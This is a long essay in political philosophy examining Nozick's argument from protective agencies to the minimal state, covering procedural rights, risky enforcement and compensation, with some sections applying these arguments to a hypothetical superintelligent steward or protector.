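But Bader acknowledges that this argument depends heavily on economics. If protection is not a natural monopoly, the closest innocent world contains competing agencies, and the same argument supports anarchism. Whether the state is justified would then depend on whether cartels of protectors are stable. That question is disputed, and it is a weak basis for justifying the state because the protection industry has hardly ever existed in the form Nozick describes.

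### A steward without clients

Some recent proposals would entrust peacekeeping to a steward, a superintelligence aligned with its mandate and given some lasting responsibility for civilisation. A company or a government would build it, or several governments would install it by treaty. Applying Nozick's arguments or his critics' to a steward goes beyond what they wrote.

The argument for dominance might extend quite well to a superintelligence. If it could defeat any other protector, the others' clients would have the same reason to leave as agency B's. Its power might also not decline with distance. Davidson thought it was a defect in Nozick's theory that the protector would have to be universal, but that may be true of a superintelligent one.

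It is also fairly easy to imagine how a steward could arise without wronging anyone. A company could offer protection by an AI system, and nearly everyone could choose to buy it. But that possibility would not justify a steward that someone, such as a laboratory, simply switched on. Nozick's agency needs further justification only for how it treats a few independents, because its clients have agreed to leave enforcement to it. A steward that was simply switched on would have no clients, so it would need that justification for how it treats everyone.

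Even a deliberately designed state would wrong no one if everyone consented to it. But builders who lack that consent can't easily rely on Bader's counterfactual argument, by claiming that the world would have ended up with a single AI protector even if everyone had respected everyone else's rights. Bader's principle is meant to repair past wrongs, and someone who is still planning a theft can't appeal to the rules for repairing thefts. Bader also holds that a transition to more just institutions must respect side-constraints, so a steward could not rightly seize power even to replace unjust states with something closer to a minimal one.

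A treaty looks more like the agencies' agreement on a common judge. Governments could promise to submit their disputes to the steward and to stop building rivals to it, and these promises could bind the governments themselves. It is much more doubtful that they could also consent on behalf of their citizens. Warren's principle is that informed consent justifies what an institution does to the person who gave it. Nozick holds that the limits on what people may do to each other also limit what they may do through a state. An agency can act for its clients because they hired it, but most citizens never hired their government. In his essay on de facto monopolies, Bader argues that neither political authority nor political obligation plausibly exists without consent. On these premises, a government cannot waive an objecting citizen's rights by signing a treaty.

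Many people would reject these premises and say that a fairly elected government may commit a dissenting minority to the treaty. They could then defend the treaty on democratic grounds without Nozick's argument, which tries to justify the state to people who never agreed to be governed.

A defender of the treaty might also appeal to hypothetical consent. Warren gives the example of a man who passes out on an aeroplane. A doctor may treat him because he can't be asked and would surely agree. The comparison fails for people alive when the treaty is signed, because they can refuse and some would. It fits people not yet born better, since they can't be asked, but we can't assume they would agree to a protector they could never dismiss. Rothbard denies that anyone may surrender the rights of his descendants, and thinks nobody can permanently sign away even his own right to control his body and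 will. If he is right, even a unanimous vote could not make a steward's mandate permanent.

Consent can also fail because of what happens if people refuse. Bader imagines a dictator who lets his subjects found a new state by unanimous agreement but stays in power otherwise. Even if everyone signs, he doubts their consent would fully justify the new state, because the alternative was unjust. A treaty would have the same defect if one country was about to impose its own superintelligence on everyone else and offered a shared steward instead. Consent can still be valid when the alternative is dangerous but nobody is threatening anyone. For example, a patient can validly consent to an operation he would die without, as long as the surgeon didn't poison him.

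## When may the protector stop people from enforcing their own rights?

The dominant agency's clients have agreed to leave punishment to it, but the few independents living among them have not. Nozick cannot say that independents do wrong simply by enforcing their rights. As Paul (1977) points out in *Nozick, Anarchism and Procedural Rights*, Nozick doesn't dispute that natural rights and anarchism are logically compatible.

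Suppose someone steals a horse overnight from Ruth, an independent. She compares hoofprints, questions the neighbours and concludes that Tom, a client of the agency, is the thief. Her method convicts one in five innocent suspects and clears one in five guilty ones, but Tom did take the horse. Ruth goes to his house to fetch it and to lock him in her barn for a month. May the agency stop her, or punish her if she has already done it? The example isn't Nozick's, but his argument has to cover cases like it.

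### Why not wait and see?

Nozick first considers two milder options. Under one, the clients forbid independents to enter their land unless they give up the right to punish. The agency's territory would then have holes where independents own land. But an independent with a helicopter, or with a device that works at a distance, could still retaliate. Nozick also thinks that a victim may trespass to collect what an offender owes and refuses to hand over, so Tom couldn't keep Ruth away just by owning the land around his house.

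The agency could instead let Ruth go ahead, check her verdict afterwards and punish her only if she was wrong. Ruth would then go free, because Tom is guilty. But an innocent person might be dead by the time anyone checked. Nozick therefore thinks that a high enough probability of a mistake, even one well short of certainty, justifies stopping her until the agency has investigated.

Nozick also considers a reply from Ruth, the independent. She can say that Tom deserves punishment, that she has a right to punish him, and that it isn't her fault if the agency doesn't know this. Nozick asks whether the agency must then stand aside, and whether she could demand on the same grounds that Tom himself not resist.

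### How unreliable is too unreliable?

Nozick shows that it would be too demanding to give everyone a right to the safest known method, meaning the one least likely to punish an innocent person. Any method becomes safer if the judge holds a lottery after each conviction and punishes only one convict in ten. With Ruth's method, an innocent suspect's chance of punishment would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent, and a second lottery would cut it to 0.2 percent. If she kept adding lotteries, she would end up punishing almost nobody, guilty or innocent.

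Strict safeguards protect me from wrongful punishment, but they also let more thieves go free, which makes it more likely that someone will rob me. Nozick imagines each person choosing the safeguards that minimise the total undeserved harm they can expect. But people dislike these harms to different degrees. Suppose a stricter rule of evidence lowers everyone's risk of wrongful punishment by one in a thousand and raises everyone's risk of robbery by two in a thousand. Someone who finds the two harms equally bad will reject the rule, while someone who finds wrongful punishment three times as bad will accept it. Some people also value punishing the guilty for its own sake. Nozick doubts that natural law settles who is right.

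He concludes that the agency may not ban a method just because it convicts slightly more innocent people than the agency's own, because somebody else will find the agency's method slightly too risky. People must tolerate methods in the "neighborhood" of their own, but they may forbid far riskier ones. If the agency convicts one innocent suspect in a hundred, Ruth's method is twenty times as dangerous and probably falls outside the neighborhood. If the agency convicts one in six, it has little ground to object to hers.

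Nozick doesn't say where the neighbourhood ends. He also admits that two groups may each consider their own method safe and the other's very dangerous, and may then disagree about every procedure for settling the dispute.

### Does a guilty man have a procedural right?

One of Nozick's two arguments for banning Ruth's bad method relies on a procedural right of Tom's. Anyone who wants to punish Tom must make available enough information to show that their method is reliable and fair, or at least no less so than other methods in use. Until they do, Tom may resist. If he examines the information and finds the method acceptable, he must submit to it, although he may still resist a particular verdict because he is innocent. He can also authorise his agency to examine the information and resist on his behalf.

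This right is weaker than a veto. Nozick says the agency may not punish people just for using a method it hasn't approved in advance, because no individual has the right to do that. If Tom had such a right, he could refuse to approve any method and then punish whoever punished him. The difference may be small in practice, because Nozick expects the agency to publish a list of the methods it accepts and thinks that only "a brave soul indeed" would use a known method that isn't on it.

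But Tom did steal the horse, and Nozick wonders what a guilty man would be defending himself against: "Too high a probability of a punishment he deserves?" If guilty people have no right not to be judged by unreliable methods, Tom has no such right to transfer to his agency.

The agency can still make Ruth wait, because unlike Tom, it doesn't know whether he is guilty. It may investigate, and it must let her go ahead if it finds him guilty. It would probably owe her compensation for the delay, which it could recover from Tom if he had falsely claimed to be innocent. This is the most convincing part of Nozick's argument, since Ruth loses only time. But it doesn't show that the agency may punish her if she has already locked Tom up, because by then the agency can find out that he was guilty.

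Nozick compares an unreliable enforcer to someone who plays Russian roulette on another person, imposing a risk even if the gun doesn't fire. He thinks the agency may forbid unreliable punishment if it happens often enough to spread fear. If Ruth only took back her horse, which people don't much fear, he would leave matters as they are, provided that Tom was guilty and she took no more than he owed. The case is difficult when a punishment is rare but frightening to undergo, and the person deserved it. Punishing Ruth for it would discourage her from using her method on innocent people, but Nozick concedes that a measure isn't permissible just because it would deter.

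In *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, Varden (2009) argues that Nozick faces a problem whether or not the guilty have procedural rights. If they don't, the agency can't exercise such rights for them. If they do, an offender's agency can change what his victim has to prove. She imagines a man whose neighbour rapes him in his own kitchen in broad daylight and leaves no physical evidence. In a state of nature, the victim could act on what he saw, but an agency that wasn't there will require more than his word.

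Varden then supposes that the victim catches the rapist and locks him up, and that the rapist shouts that he has authorised another neighbour to exercise his procedural rights. That announcement alone would make his punishment depend on a third person's agreement, and it is hard to see how the victim would still have a natural right of enforcement. Ruth would be in a similar position if she had watched Tom lead the horse away. Her method's error rate would no longer matter much, and the agency would be asking her to convince people who knew less than she did.

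### Acting without knowing enough

Nozick's other argument concerns what Ruth may do given what she knows, and it doesn't require Tom to have a procedural right. Nozick imagines someone who takes an object from a thief without knowing that it is stolen. Assuming anyone may take stolen goods from a thief, this person doesn't violate the thief's rights. Nozick thinks he still acts wrongly, because he didn't know that he had a right to take the object.

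Nozick gives three versions of the principle behind this, and regards each as weaker than the one before:

1. If an act would violate someone's rights unless condition C holds, a person who doesn't know that C holds may not do it.
2. If a person *knows* that an act would violate someone's rights unless C holds, he may not do it without knowing that C holds.
3. If a person knows that an act would violate someone's rights unless C holds, he may not do it unless he has ascertained that C holds by being in the best feasible position to find out.

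He needs only the last version, which also spares him an argument with sceptics who deny that anyone really knows anything.

Here, the act is locking Tom up, and C is the condition that Tom is guilty. Ruth knows that locking up an innocent man would violate his rights. To judge whether she has ascertained that Tom is guilty, we need to know how likely her verdict is to be right, which depends on both her error rate and how many people she tests. Suppose that she tests two men, one of whom is the thief. A conviction is then right 80 percent of the time. If she tests ten men, one of whom is the thief, she has an 80 percent chance of convicting him, but she also convicts 1.8 of the nine innocent men on average, so only about 31 percent of her convictions are right.

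Under Nozick's principle, Ruth may not punish Tom on such evidence, even though he is guilty and punishing him would not violate his rights. Nozick adds that anyone may punish her for doing so if they have properly established that she broke the rule. The agency therefore has to show that her inquiry was poor, but doesn't have to show that Tom is innocent. Nozick leaves open whether Tom also has a procedural right, since he thinks the ban is justified either way.

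Mack objects to this step in his entry on Nozick for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If "impermissible" only means morally defective, it doesn't follow that anyone may use force to prevent or punish the act. Mocking a grieving man is wrong, for example, but nobody may lock you up for it. If "impermissible" means that the act violates a right, or something equivalent, Nozick has assumed the procedural right that this argument was supposed to do without. He therefore still has to explain why the agency may use force against Ruth when, by his own account, she has violated nobody's rights. Under the protector's paradox, a protector may not use force against someone in her position.

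*Nozick’s Failed Defense of the Just State* (Roark, 2007) makes the anarchist's objection that if Jim breaks Joe's arm, Joe may use force to get restitution, and any third party who stops him, including a state, acts unjustly. But Roark doubts that there is a right to punish beyond what compensates the victim. On his view, Ruth may fetch her horse and collect for the work she lost. If that covers her loss, she has no right to lock Tom up as well, however reliable her method is. Much of the disagreement about Ruth therefore depends on whether private people may punish or only recover what they have lost.

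### A monopoly without a special right

The agency claims only rights that Ruth also has. Like the agency, she may examine the methods that others want to use on her and resist any that are unreliable. Suppose the agency accuses her of trespassing and she considers its court biased. If she is right, Nozick's principle allows her to resist. But the agency trusts its own court and will punish her for resisting.

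Nozick thinks the agency has a de facto monopoly because the right to stop defective procedures includes stopping other people from exercising that right wrongly, and only the most powerful enforcer can do that to everybody. Warren notes that Nozick has to let the agency act on what it believes about risk. If it could stop only procedures that really were too risky, the argument could not proceed until it was settled which ones those were.

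Mack compares the agency to someone who reaches an abandoned $20 bill before another passer-by. Both were free to pick it up, and the quicker one doesn't wrong the slower one by taking it. But Mack wonders in a note whether the agency is more like someone who pushes the other person aside to get the bill. The second comparison seems closer, because Ruth can no longer use a right she already had, whereas the slower passer-by only misses a windfall.

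Nozick accepts one large gap in the monopoly. If Ruth accuses Sam, another independent, and both are satisfied with her method, the agency may not interfere, even though the method is as unreliable as it was for Tom. It could protect Sam if he were an unwilling victim, but not from a risk he accepts. Nozick thinks that such an agency can still be a state, and suggests that every state should let people opt out in this way. Warren points out that some people would deny that it is a state if it leaves violent disputes alone.

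It is less clear what the agency may do about Clara, an independent whose method is as reliable as its own. On one of two readings Varden finds in Nozick's text, the agency bans all private punishment of its clients because many independents use bad methods. Clara then loses her right to punish Tom because of what Ruth does. The agency, which represents Tom, also chooses the procedure by which Clara must prove his guilt and decides whether she has proved it. Varden concludes that the agency then rules by force rather than by right.

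On the other reading, the agency bans only unreliable methods, so Clara may carry on. This is fairer to Clara, but it makes the monopoly much less complete. Warren similarly argues that if the dominant agency considers a rival agency's procedure safe enough, it has no ground for shielding its clients from that procedure.

In his reconstruction, Mack tries to fill this gap with a right to assurance. Under this right, the agency may require Clara to submit her method for regular inspection and to give up whatever it judges too risky. If she refuses, it may treat her as unreliable even if her method is safe. Mack thinks this is how Nozick would turn independent agencies into dependent affiliates.

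But he also notices that Nozick uses "unreliable" both for dangerous enforcers and for safe ones who refuse supervision, which hides the need for a separate argument about the safe ones. Ruth's method endangers innocent people, while Clara merely refuses to let Tom's agency supervise her. Clara has as much right to inspect the agency as it has to inspect her, but she lacks the power to insist on it.

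### Does fear of risk justify too much?

Warren quotes Rothbard's complaint that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". If the agency may stop Ruth because its clients fear her mistakes, it could presumably stop anyone they feared enough, and the minimal state would soon become a maximal one.

Nozick could answer that everyone acts on probabilities. Someone who points a gun at you hasn't shot you yet, and the gun may not be loaded. Warren thinks this is probably the best reply available to Nozick, but he rejects it for two reasons. First, Nozick also allows force when the risk is *unknown*, because the agency may stop a procedure it has too little information about. That would allow force against a great many harmless people.

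Warren also sees a difference in kind between an armed robber entering your house and a group of known robbers meeting for pizza. We can reasonably judge that the armed robber has begun to cross a boundary, but the meeting only makes a crossing more likely. Warren would allow defence against aggressive actions, which he would not define by a probability threshold. He admits that this account doesn't obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments.

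Warren's test doesn't settle Ruth's case either. Ruth is standing at Tom's door with a rope, and anyone can see that she is about to use force. But the agency can't tell whether she is entitled to use it or is an aggressor until it finds out whether Tom took the horse. Nozick's appeal to uncertainty therefore seems right here, since the agency has to decide before it knows the facts. Warren's objection is much stronger against a ban on a method that has hurt nobody and that the agency knows too little about.

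Mack defends a middle course with the example of a huge dead tree on your neighbour's land. If a storm comes, the tree has perhaps a 10 percent chance of falling on your house. That may be more risk than you should have to tolerate, but not enough to justify making your neighbour bear the whole cost of removing the tree. Mack thinks you may require him to remove it if you pay some or all of the bill, as Nozick's principle of compensation suggests.

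This is plausible when you know the risk. If you knew nothing about the tree, you could reasonably ask to have it inspected, but not to have it cut down just because nobody had looked. So the example supports a right to inspect Clara's method better than a right to ban it.

Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, thinks Nozick goes wrong by treating each risky act as an isolated event between two people. In ordinary life, everyone both creates risks and bears them, as drivers do. If a hundred independents each tried one innocent client a year by methods like Ruth's, they would convict about twenty of those clients. We can't tell how many such trials a society should tolerate by looking only at Ruth and Tom. Rabinowitz argues that we need public rules about who may impose which risks, and democratic procedures for choosing the people who write and enforce those rules.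 He adds that a night-watchman state could have such rules.

Varden also thinks that only a public authority can enforce a particular procedure without subjecting other people to someone's private choice, since many different procedures are reasonable.

These proposals would give Ruth a better justification than the agency's greater strength. But they also give the protector a right that no individual had in the state of nature, which Nozick was trying to avoid, and an anarchist will ask where that right comes from.

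### A protector that is almost never wrong

Nozick's enforcers are all human, and he doesn't discuss what would happen if one were vastly more reliable than the rest. Suppose the protector is a superintelligence that convicts one innocent suspect in a million, while the best human court convicts one in a hundred. The inference that follows is based on Nozick's principles, but neither he nor these critics draw it.

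If the protector may forbid every method that is much less reliable than its own, it may forbid all human courts, because even the best one is ten thousand times as likely as the protector to convict an innocent suspect. The protector could therefore gain the right to outlaw human courts just by improving its own procedures, even though the courts had become no worse. One could avoid this result by saying that a method that was reliable enough before is still reliable enough, but Nozick gives no absolute standard of reliability to support this.

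The epistemic principle is harder to apply, because Nozick doesn't say for whom the "best feasible position" has to be feasible. If he means the best position that anyone could be in, only the protector is in it, and no human may punish on her own findings. Read literally, the principle would then forbid Ruth to punish Tom even if she *knew* he was guilty, because she hadn't found out from the best position. In that respect, Nozick's third version is stricter than his second, although he calls it weaker.

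If he means the best position that Ruth herself could reach, the answer depends on whether she can consult the protector. If she can easily get its verdict, she must ask the protector before punishing Tom. If it refuses to answer, her own careful inquiry may be the best she can do.

Even so, the principle doesn't forbid all human self-enforcement. Once the protector has told Ruth that Tom took the horse, she seems to have ascertained his guilt, and the principle gives no reason to stop her from locking him up herself. The protector's superior accuracy therefore supports a near-monopoly on deciding who is guilty, but not on using force. To keep punishment for itself, the protector would need a further argument, such as that Ruth would punish Tom too harshly.

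Some people could also enforce their rights without asking the protector first. Someone who is fighting off an attacker has no time to ask. A victim who saw his attacker's face may know more than a protector that wasn't watching, as in Varden's example. The protector could remove this exception only by watching people at home. Sam could still accept Ruth's method, because Nozick allows people to agree to a less reliable procedure.

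Correctly identifying who took the horse also doesn't settle how many wrongful convictions we should accept to prevent more robberies. Even if a superintelligence could predict the effects of each rule better than anyone else, people who fear prison more than robbery would still want a different rule from people who fear robbery more.

The protector would also have to show people that it was reliable. To be 95 percent confident that it convicts fewer than one innocent suspect in a million, they would need to see it try about three million innocent suspects without convicting any of them. For an error rate of one in a hundred, about three hundred trials would be enough. They would also need an independent way of knowing that these suspects were innocent, which might be difficult in the cases where the protector's judgement was much better than theirs. Without this evidence, Nozick's principle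 would allow Ruth to resist the protector, however accurate it was, as she could resist any unknown system. But a protector that was confident of its accuracy and acted as Nozick's agency does would punish her for resisting.

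## What does the protector owe the people it restrains?

Suppose the agency may forbid Ruth to use her unreliable method on its clients. The ban still leaves her worse off, because she can no longer credibly threaten to come after Tom if he steals from her again, or after any other client who steals from her. Nozick thinks the clients who gain safety from the ban must compensate her for this, and that in doing so they turn the ultraminimal state into a minimal one.

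But if a payment can make it permissible to restrain Ruth, why can't people do anything they like to each other as long as they pay for it? Nozick spends much of his fourth chapter on this question.

### Why paying is not always enough

Nozick defines *full compensation* using indifference curves, each of which joins situations that a person finds equally good. A payment fully compensates Ruth for an act if the act and the payment together leave her on at least as high a curve as she would have been on without either. If Tom's cattle break her fence and her horses get out, and this is as bad for her as losing 300, then 300 fully compensates her. Nozick also assumes that victims take reasonable care. If Ruth could have caught the horses within an hour but let them wander for a week, Tom owes only what a reasonably prudent owner would have lost.

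Nozick objects to allowing every crossing that someone pays for, because full compensation only leaves the victim no worse off, so the person who crosses takes all the gains from trade. Suppose Tom would pay up to 900 to graze his cattle in Ruth's meadow for the summer, and Ruth would accept anything above 400. If he has to ask her, they will probably agree on a price in between, and both will gain. If he may drive his cattle in and compensate her afterwards, he pays 400 and keeps the surplus of 500. A rule could instead require *market compensation*, the price they would have agreed on, but Nozick thinks the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

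Some acts also frighten people even when they know they will be fully compensated. Someone who slips outside a house, breaks his arm and collects $2,000 may seem lucky, but if a stranger says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. An attacker could compensate his victim for that fear, but nobody would compensate all the other people who were afraid but weren't attacked. Nozick thinks this is a reason to forbid assault but not every boundary crossing, since few people would spend a month afraid that someone might take their car and pay them for the inconvenience. He admits that this explanation isn't very deep if people who grew up among such assaults would learn to tolerate them.

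His remaining reason concerns people who hope to cross without paying. Let *p* be the chance of getting caught and *G* the gain from getting away with it. Someone who gets caught must give back whatever is left of the loot and also bear three costs: further compensation to the victim (*C*), the distress and disgrace of arrest and trial (*D*), and the expense of catching and trying him (*E*). Deterrence is likely to fail if

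*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Nozick gives no figures, but suppose a stolen horse is worth 1,000 to the thief, *C* is 200, *D* is 300 and *E* is 500. If the agency catches three thieves in ten, the expected cost of stealing is 300 and the expected gain is 700. Theft remains profitable until the agency catches half of the thieves. Adding a deserved punishment that is as bad for the thief as losing another 1,000 raises the expected cost to 600, which is still less than the expected gain. Nozick uses this problem to challenge people who think punishment should never exceed what the criminal deserves, since they may have to accept many crimes they could have deterred.

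If the agency catches 99 thieves in 100, a thief's expected gain falls to 10, and the expected cost is 990 even without punishment. A protector that detected nearly every crossing would therefore lose this reason for punishing people on top of making them pay compensation. It might also lose the argument from fear, because Nozick says that argument fails if the duty to compensate deters enough attacks that people are not afraid. But it would still have a reason to make Tom ask before he uses the meadow, because even perfect detection would not divide the gains from trade fairly.

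Nozick doesn't go to the other extreme and forbid every crossing without consent. If we punished accidents, even people with the best intentions couldn't be sure of avoiding punishment. Asking permission may also be impossible or very expensive, because nobody knows who the victim will be or because he can't be reached. Nozick would allow some of these crossings if nobody fears them, their benefits are great enough and the victim is compensated, though he admits that he has no precise rule. But he doesn't treat a victim's refusal as a reason to go ahead without consent. That makes Ruth's case awkward, because the agency could ask her to give up her method and she would say no.

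### The epileptic driver

To deal with such cases, Nozick introduces the principle of compensation. His main example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can know that in advance, so other people may keep him off the road for their own safety. This seriously disadvantages him because almost everyone in his society depends on a car, and Nozick thinks it would be unfair to make him bear the whole burden of other people's uncertainty.

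Suppose a man barred from driving now needs taxis costing 6,000 a year, while running a car would have cost him 4,000. The people who gain safety owe him 2,000, because he would have spent the other 4,000 anyway. They don't owe him anything for the lost pleasure of driving, unless losing it leaves him badly off compared with other people. Full compensation would cover that pleasure too.

Nozick first tries to limit the principle to activities, such as driving, that nearly everyone engages in and that matter in most people's lives. This would exclude playing Russian roulette on strangers. But the test depends too heavily on how we describe an act, because everyone has fun, and Russian roulette can be described as a dangerous way of "having fun". He therefore asks whether a ban leaves someone disadvantaged *compared with the normal situation*. A manufacturer who may not use a dangerous process,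 but has other profitable ones, gets no compensation. If the process were his only possible way of earning a living, Nozick would consider compensating him. He even considers paying a man whose only possible enjoyment is playing Russian roulette on others with a gun with 100,000 chambers, though he calls both suppositions extravagant.

Many readers have thought that this principle makes no sense, because if I have a right to stop you, I shouldn't have to pay, and if I have no such right, paying can't give me one. Nozick raises this dilemma himself and replies that I may have a right to forbid something *only if* I compensate you. Jeffrey Paul and other critics pressed the dilemma anyway, but conditional permissions of this kind are familiar. Many legal systems, for example, let a government take land for a railway only if it pays the owner. Nozick still has to explain why the payment can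 be so low, since the landowner normally gets at least market value.

Nozick answers by distinguishing productive from unproductive exchanges. A client who buys a saddle from Ruth is better off than if she had nothing to do with him, but a client who buys her promise not to try him by her bad method is not. Nozick compares her to an author who has discovered someone's secret. The author may charge for leaving it out of a book, but only as much as he loses in royalties, even if the frightened subject would pay more.

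Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, sorts Nozick's examples into three groups:

- If the people who impose a ban benefit from having the other person around to trade with, they owe market compensation.
- If they would be better off without him, but he has his own reasons for the risky activity, they owe compensation for disadvantage only.
- If he threatens the activity just to get paid for stopping, they owe nothing.

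Ruth belongs in the second group, because she wants to punish thieves and isn't trying to sell her restraint. This explains fairly well why she can't charge innocent clients a high price for leaving them alone. It is less convincing for Tom, who did steal her horse, because Nozick notes in a parenthesis that his comparison wouldn't work if the buyer *deserved* the harm. The agency can reply only that it doesn't yet know Tom is guilty.

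Nozick is more generous to someone like Clara, whose method is reliable although the agency doesn't know it. If the agency delays her while it investigates, he thinks it owes her full compensation for the delay, whereas Ruth gets compensation only for her disadvantage.

### From the ultraminimal to the minimal state

The agency could leave Ruth unprotected and repay her whenever a client robbed her. Nozick thinks protecting her would be cheaper. If repaying losses were cheaper than preventing them, he argues, people wouldn't buy protection and would instead pool their money to insure against theft.

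The agency may charge Ruth for protection, up to what she would have spent enforcing her own rights plus whatever else she can spare without becoming disadvantaged. Suppose its cheapest policy costs 500, she saves the 100 she used to spend on pursuing thieves, and she can spare another 150. The agency then owes her the remaining 250. If her own method had taken only time and effort, she would have no savings to contribute, and the agency would owe her 350. Nozick doesn't think the agency may tell her to take a paid job to make up the difference. The agency owes nothing to an independent who saves 100 and can comfortably spare another 400.

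| Independent | Policy | Money saved | Can spare | Agency owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 500 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Ruth, if her method cost only time | 500 | 0 | 150 | 350 |
| A richer independent | 500 | 100 | 400 | 0 |

Nozick thinks these payments make the agency a minimal state. It already had a de facto monopoly, and now it also protects people who couldn't afford its full price. He denies that this is redistribution, though it resembles a welfare programme. In his view, whether a transfer is redistributive depends on the reason for it, and the clients are paying for a burden they imposed. He imagines that the agency also sells a cheaper policy covering ordinary theft and assault but not risky private enforcement. Clients with that policy restrain nobody, so they don't have to contribute to Ruth's protection.

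The agency protects Ruth only against its own clients, which is less than the phrase "protects everyone" suggests. If another independent robs her, the agency owes her nothing, because it has never stopped her from pursuing him. She may also refuse its offer, in which case she pays no fee and gets no protection, but the ban remains. Handfield notes that she could take her compensation in money and not buy a policy. She would then remain in a state of nature with respect to the agency, and would be in a very weak position if it accused her of harming a client. He and Nozick therefore expect nearly everyone to join.

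Warren expects the opposite problem. If holdouts pay less, clients have a reason to become holdouts. A client who struggles to afford her 500 fee, and whose means are like Ruth's, could leave and get basic protection for 250. If 100 of 1,000 clients did this, the other 900 would have to make up 25,000 a year, or about 28 each. Some of them might then leave too, or switch to a cheaper competitor.

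Nozick has two replies. First, only people who would be disadvantaged by paying the full price get a discount, so richer clients gain nothing by leaving. Second, those who do leave lose the agency's protection against one another, which matters more as their number grows. In this example, one person in ten would be outside the system. Given these replies, a general collapse is unlikely if most clients can easily afford the policy. The replies are much weaker for a poor society, where most people might qualify for the discount and few would be left to pay for it.

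Nozick admits that the agency might not make these payments, and says one would feel more confident if it had some incentive to pay besides morality.

### Do rights still mean anything if others can pay to cross them?

Randy Barnett, an individualist anarchist, objected in 1977 that compensation can never justify violating a right. He wrote that all violations should be prohibited because "that's what *right* means". In his view, Nozick confuses a price, which the owner agrees to accept, with a remedy, which repairs some of the harm after a violation. A thief who takes a horse and later pays 1,000 in damages has provided a remedy, but the payment doesn't make the theft permissible.

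In a comment that Warren reports, Mack replied that Barnett begs the question. Nozick says that if the agency stops Ruth's risky enforcement and compensates her, it violates no right, not that the payment justifies a violation. Barnett assumes that every crossing without consent violates a right, which is what he and Nozick disagree about. Mack's reply is fair, but it doesn't show that Nozick is correct. Nozick doesn't derive his principle, and he admits that he isn't "completely comfortable" relying on one whose details he hasn't worked out.

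Barnett also complains that Nozick needs a "just price" for something nobody has agreed to sell. The problem isn't quite as bad as he suggests, because taxi fares and insurance premiums are real prices. But someone still has to judge how much Ruth can spare without becoming disadvantaged. The agency also sets its own premium and has hardly any competition. If it raised the premium from 500 to 700, it would owe Ruth 450 and she would still pay 250, so the increase would fall on richer people.

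The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff attacked Nozick from the left in the opening essay of a law-review symposium. The symposium's *Preface* (1977) introduces him as a well-known defender of philosophical anarchism. Wolff argues that Nozick's strong theory of rights should lead him to forbid anyone to cross another person's boundaries without consent, even with compensation. Nobody could then do anything for fear of encroaching on someone else, and we would all become "morally musclebound rights freaks". Nozick sees that this would be crazy, so he compromises. But Wolff thinks Nozick can then rely only on intuition to decide where to stop and how much compensation to require.

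Childs finds the payment itself absurd. The anarchist complains that a state has forced itself on him, and Nozick offers him "nothing less than the State" as compensation. Childs adds that the anarchist can't decline, but Warren points out that Nozick does let people refuse the agency's services. Refusing doesn't help much, though, because Nozick still has to say that the agency respected Ruth's rights by making her a fair offer, even if she thought it unfair and turned it down. Miller raises a related problem about independents who reasonably consider their own method better than the agency's. In their view, the agency takes away a good service and compensates them with a worse one.

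Mack thinks that Nozick changes his conception of rights halfway through. In the early chapters, a right is a *boundary*, which others may not cross without consent. In the fourth chapter, it becomes a *liability*, which others may cross if they pay. If a boundary protects Ruth's meadow, she can refuse any price Tom offers, whereas with only a liability she can't stop him and can only charge him afterwards. Mack suggests that one could instead read Nozick as starting with liabilities and then arguing that most of them should become boundaries. This fits the arguments about trade and fear fairly well, since they are reasons *not* to settle for payment afterwards. It fits badly with side-constraints, which were supposed to be firm from the beginning.

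Warren makes a similar charge by distinguishing three views of rights:

1. *Absolute rights* forbid every crossing unless the person has given informed consent.
2. *Bounded absolute rights* allow a few exceptions. You may treat someone who has passed out and can't be asked, avert an imminent catastrophe, or cut across a neighbour's lawn to escape an axe murderer.
3. *Restricted rights* allow further exceptions, including Nozick's exception for compensated bans on risky acts.

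Warren thinks that most natural-rights theorists accept one of the first two views, and that neither can justify a state unless everyone consents. Nozick therefore has to adopt the third. Warren adds that by offering compensation, Nozick seems to admit that the agency has done something morally questionable to Ruth.

The last two views differ less than Warren's labels suggest. The agency stops Ruth for much the same reason that the fugitive crosses the lawn, to avoid a worse boundary crossing. But the axe murderer really is chasing the fugitive, whereas Ruth's suspect may be guilty. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the *risk* of a worse crossing is enough to justify a lesser one.

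Warren also argues that these exceptions are hard to contain, because small changes in the risk we accept or the compensation we require lead to very different states. His best evidence comes from later work. Other philosophers used broader compensation principles, one of them to reconcile conscription with strong rights over oneself. Mack himself thinks Nozick's principles permit a state that taxes people, but nothing beyond that. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick called his earlier libertarianism "seriously inadequate" and accepted taxes for programmes that express a society's shared concerns, though in 2001 he told an interviewer that he had never stopped calling himself a libertarian. Warren concludes that Nozick had always held a restricted view of rights and only came to allow more exceptions.

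This is good evidence that the middle position is unstable, but the alternative also has problems. Someone who believes in absolute rights must either let the epileptic drive or say that he violates other people's rights by driving, even if he never hits anyone. Nozick's answer, to keep him off the road and pay for his taxis, seems better than either.

### Disadvantaged compared with whom?

The size of the payment depends on what Nozick means by the "normal situation", and he admits that he has no theory of disadvantage. Handfield argues that disadvantage must be measured objectively. Suppose an independent loves the thrill of hunting down thieves. The agency can protect her property as well as she did, but it can't give her the thrill, so she is worse off by her own standards. Nozick still wouldn't count her as disadvantaged. Handfield uses this to argue that Nozick's theory might even permit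 no-fault car insurance, which takes away drivers' right to sue each other for negligence and gives them a more certain but usually smaller payment.

An objective measure stops people from demanding a fortune because of unusual tastes, but it gives strange results when the people involved differ in wealth. Rabinowitz imagines very poor people who move next to a factory that puts their health at serious risk. They may order the owner to make it safe or close it. He can't afford to make it safe, so he loses his business. Because he will still live at least as well as most people, the newcomers owe him nothing, even though he was there first.

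Rabinowitz then reverses the example. A poor group uses charitable donations to open a factory, and a dangerous process is its only way out of poverty. The neighbours may forbid the process only if they pay the group enough to escape its disadvantage. That would be very expensive, so they will probably have to live with the danger until the group is no longer poor. Then they can ban the process without paying. How much danger people may impose on others would therefore depend on how poor they are.

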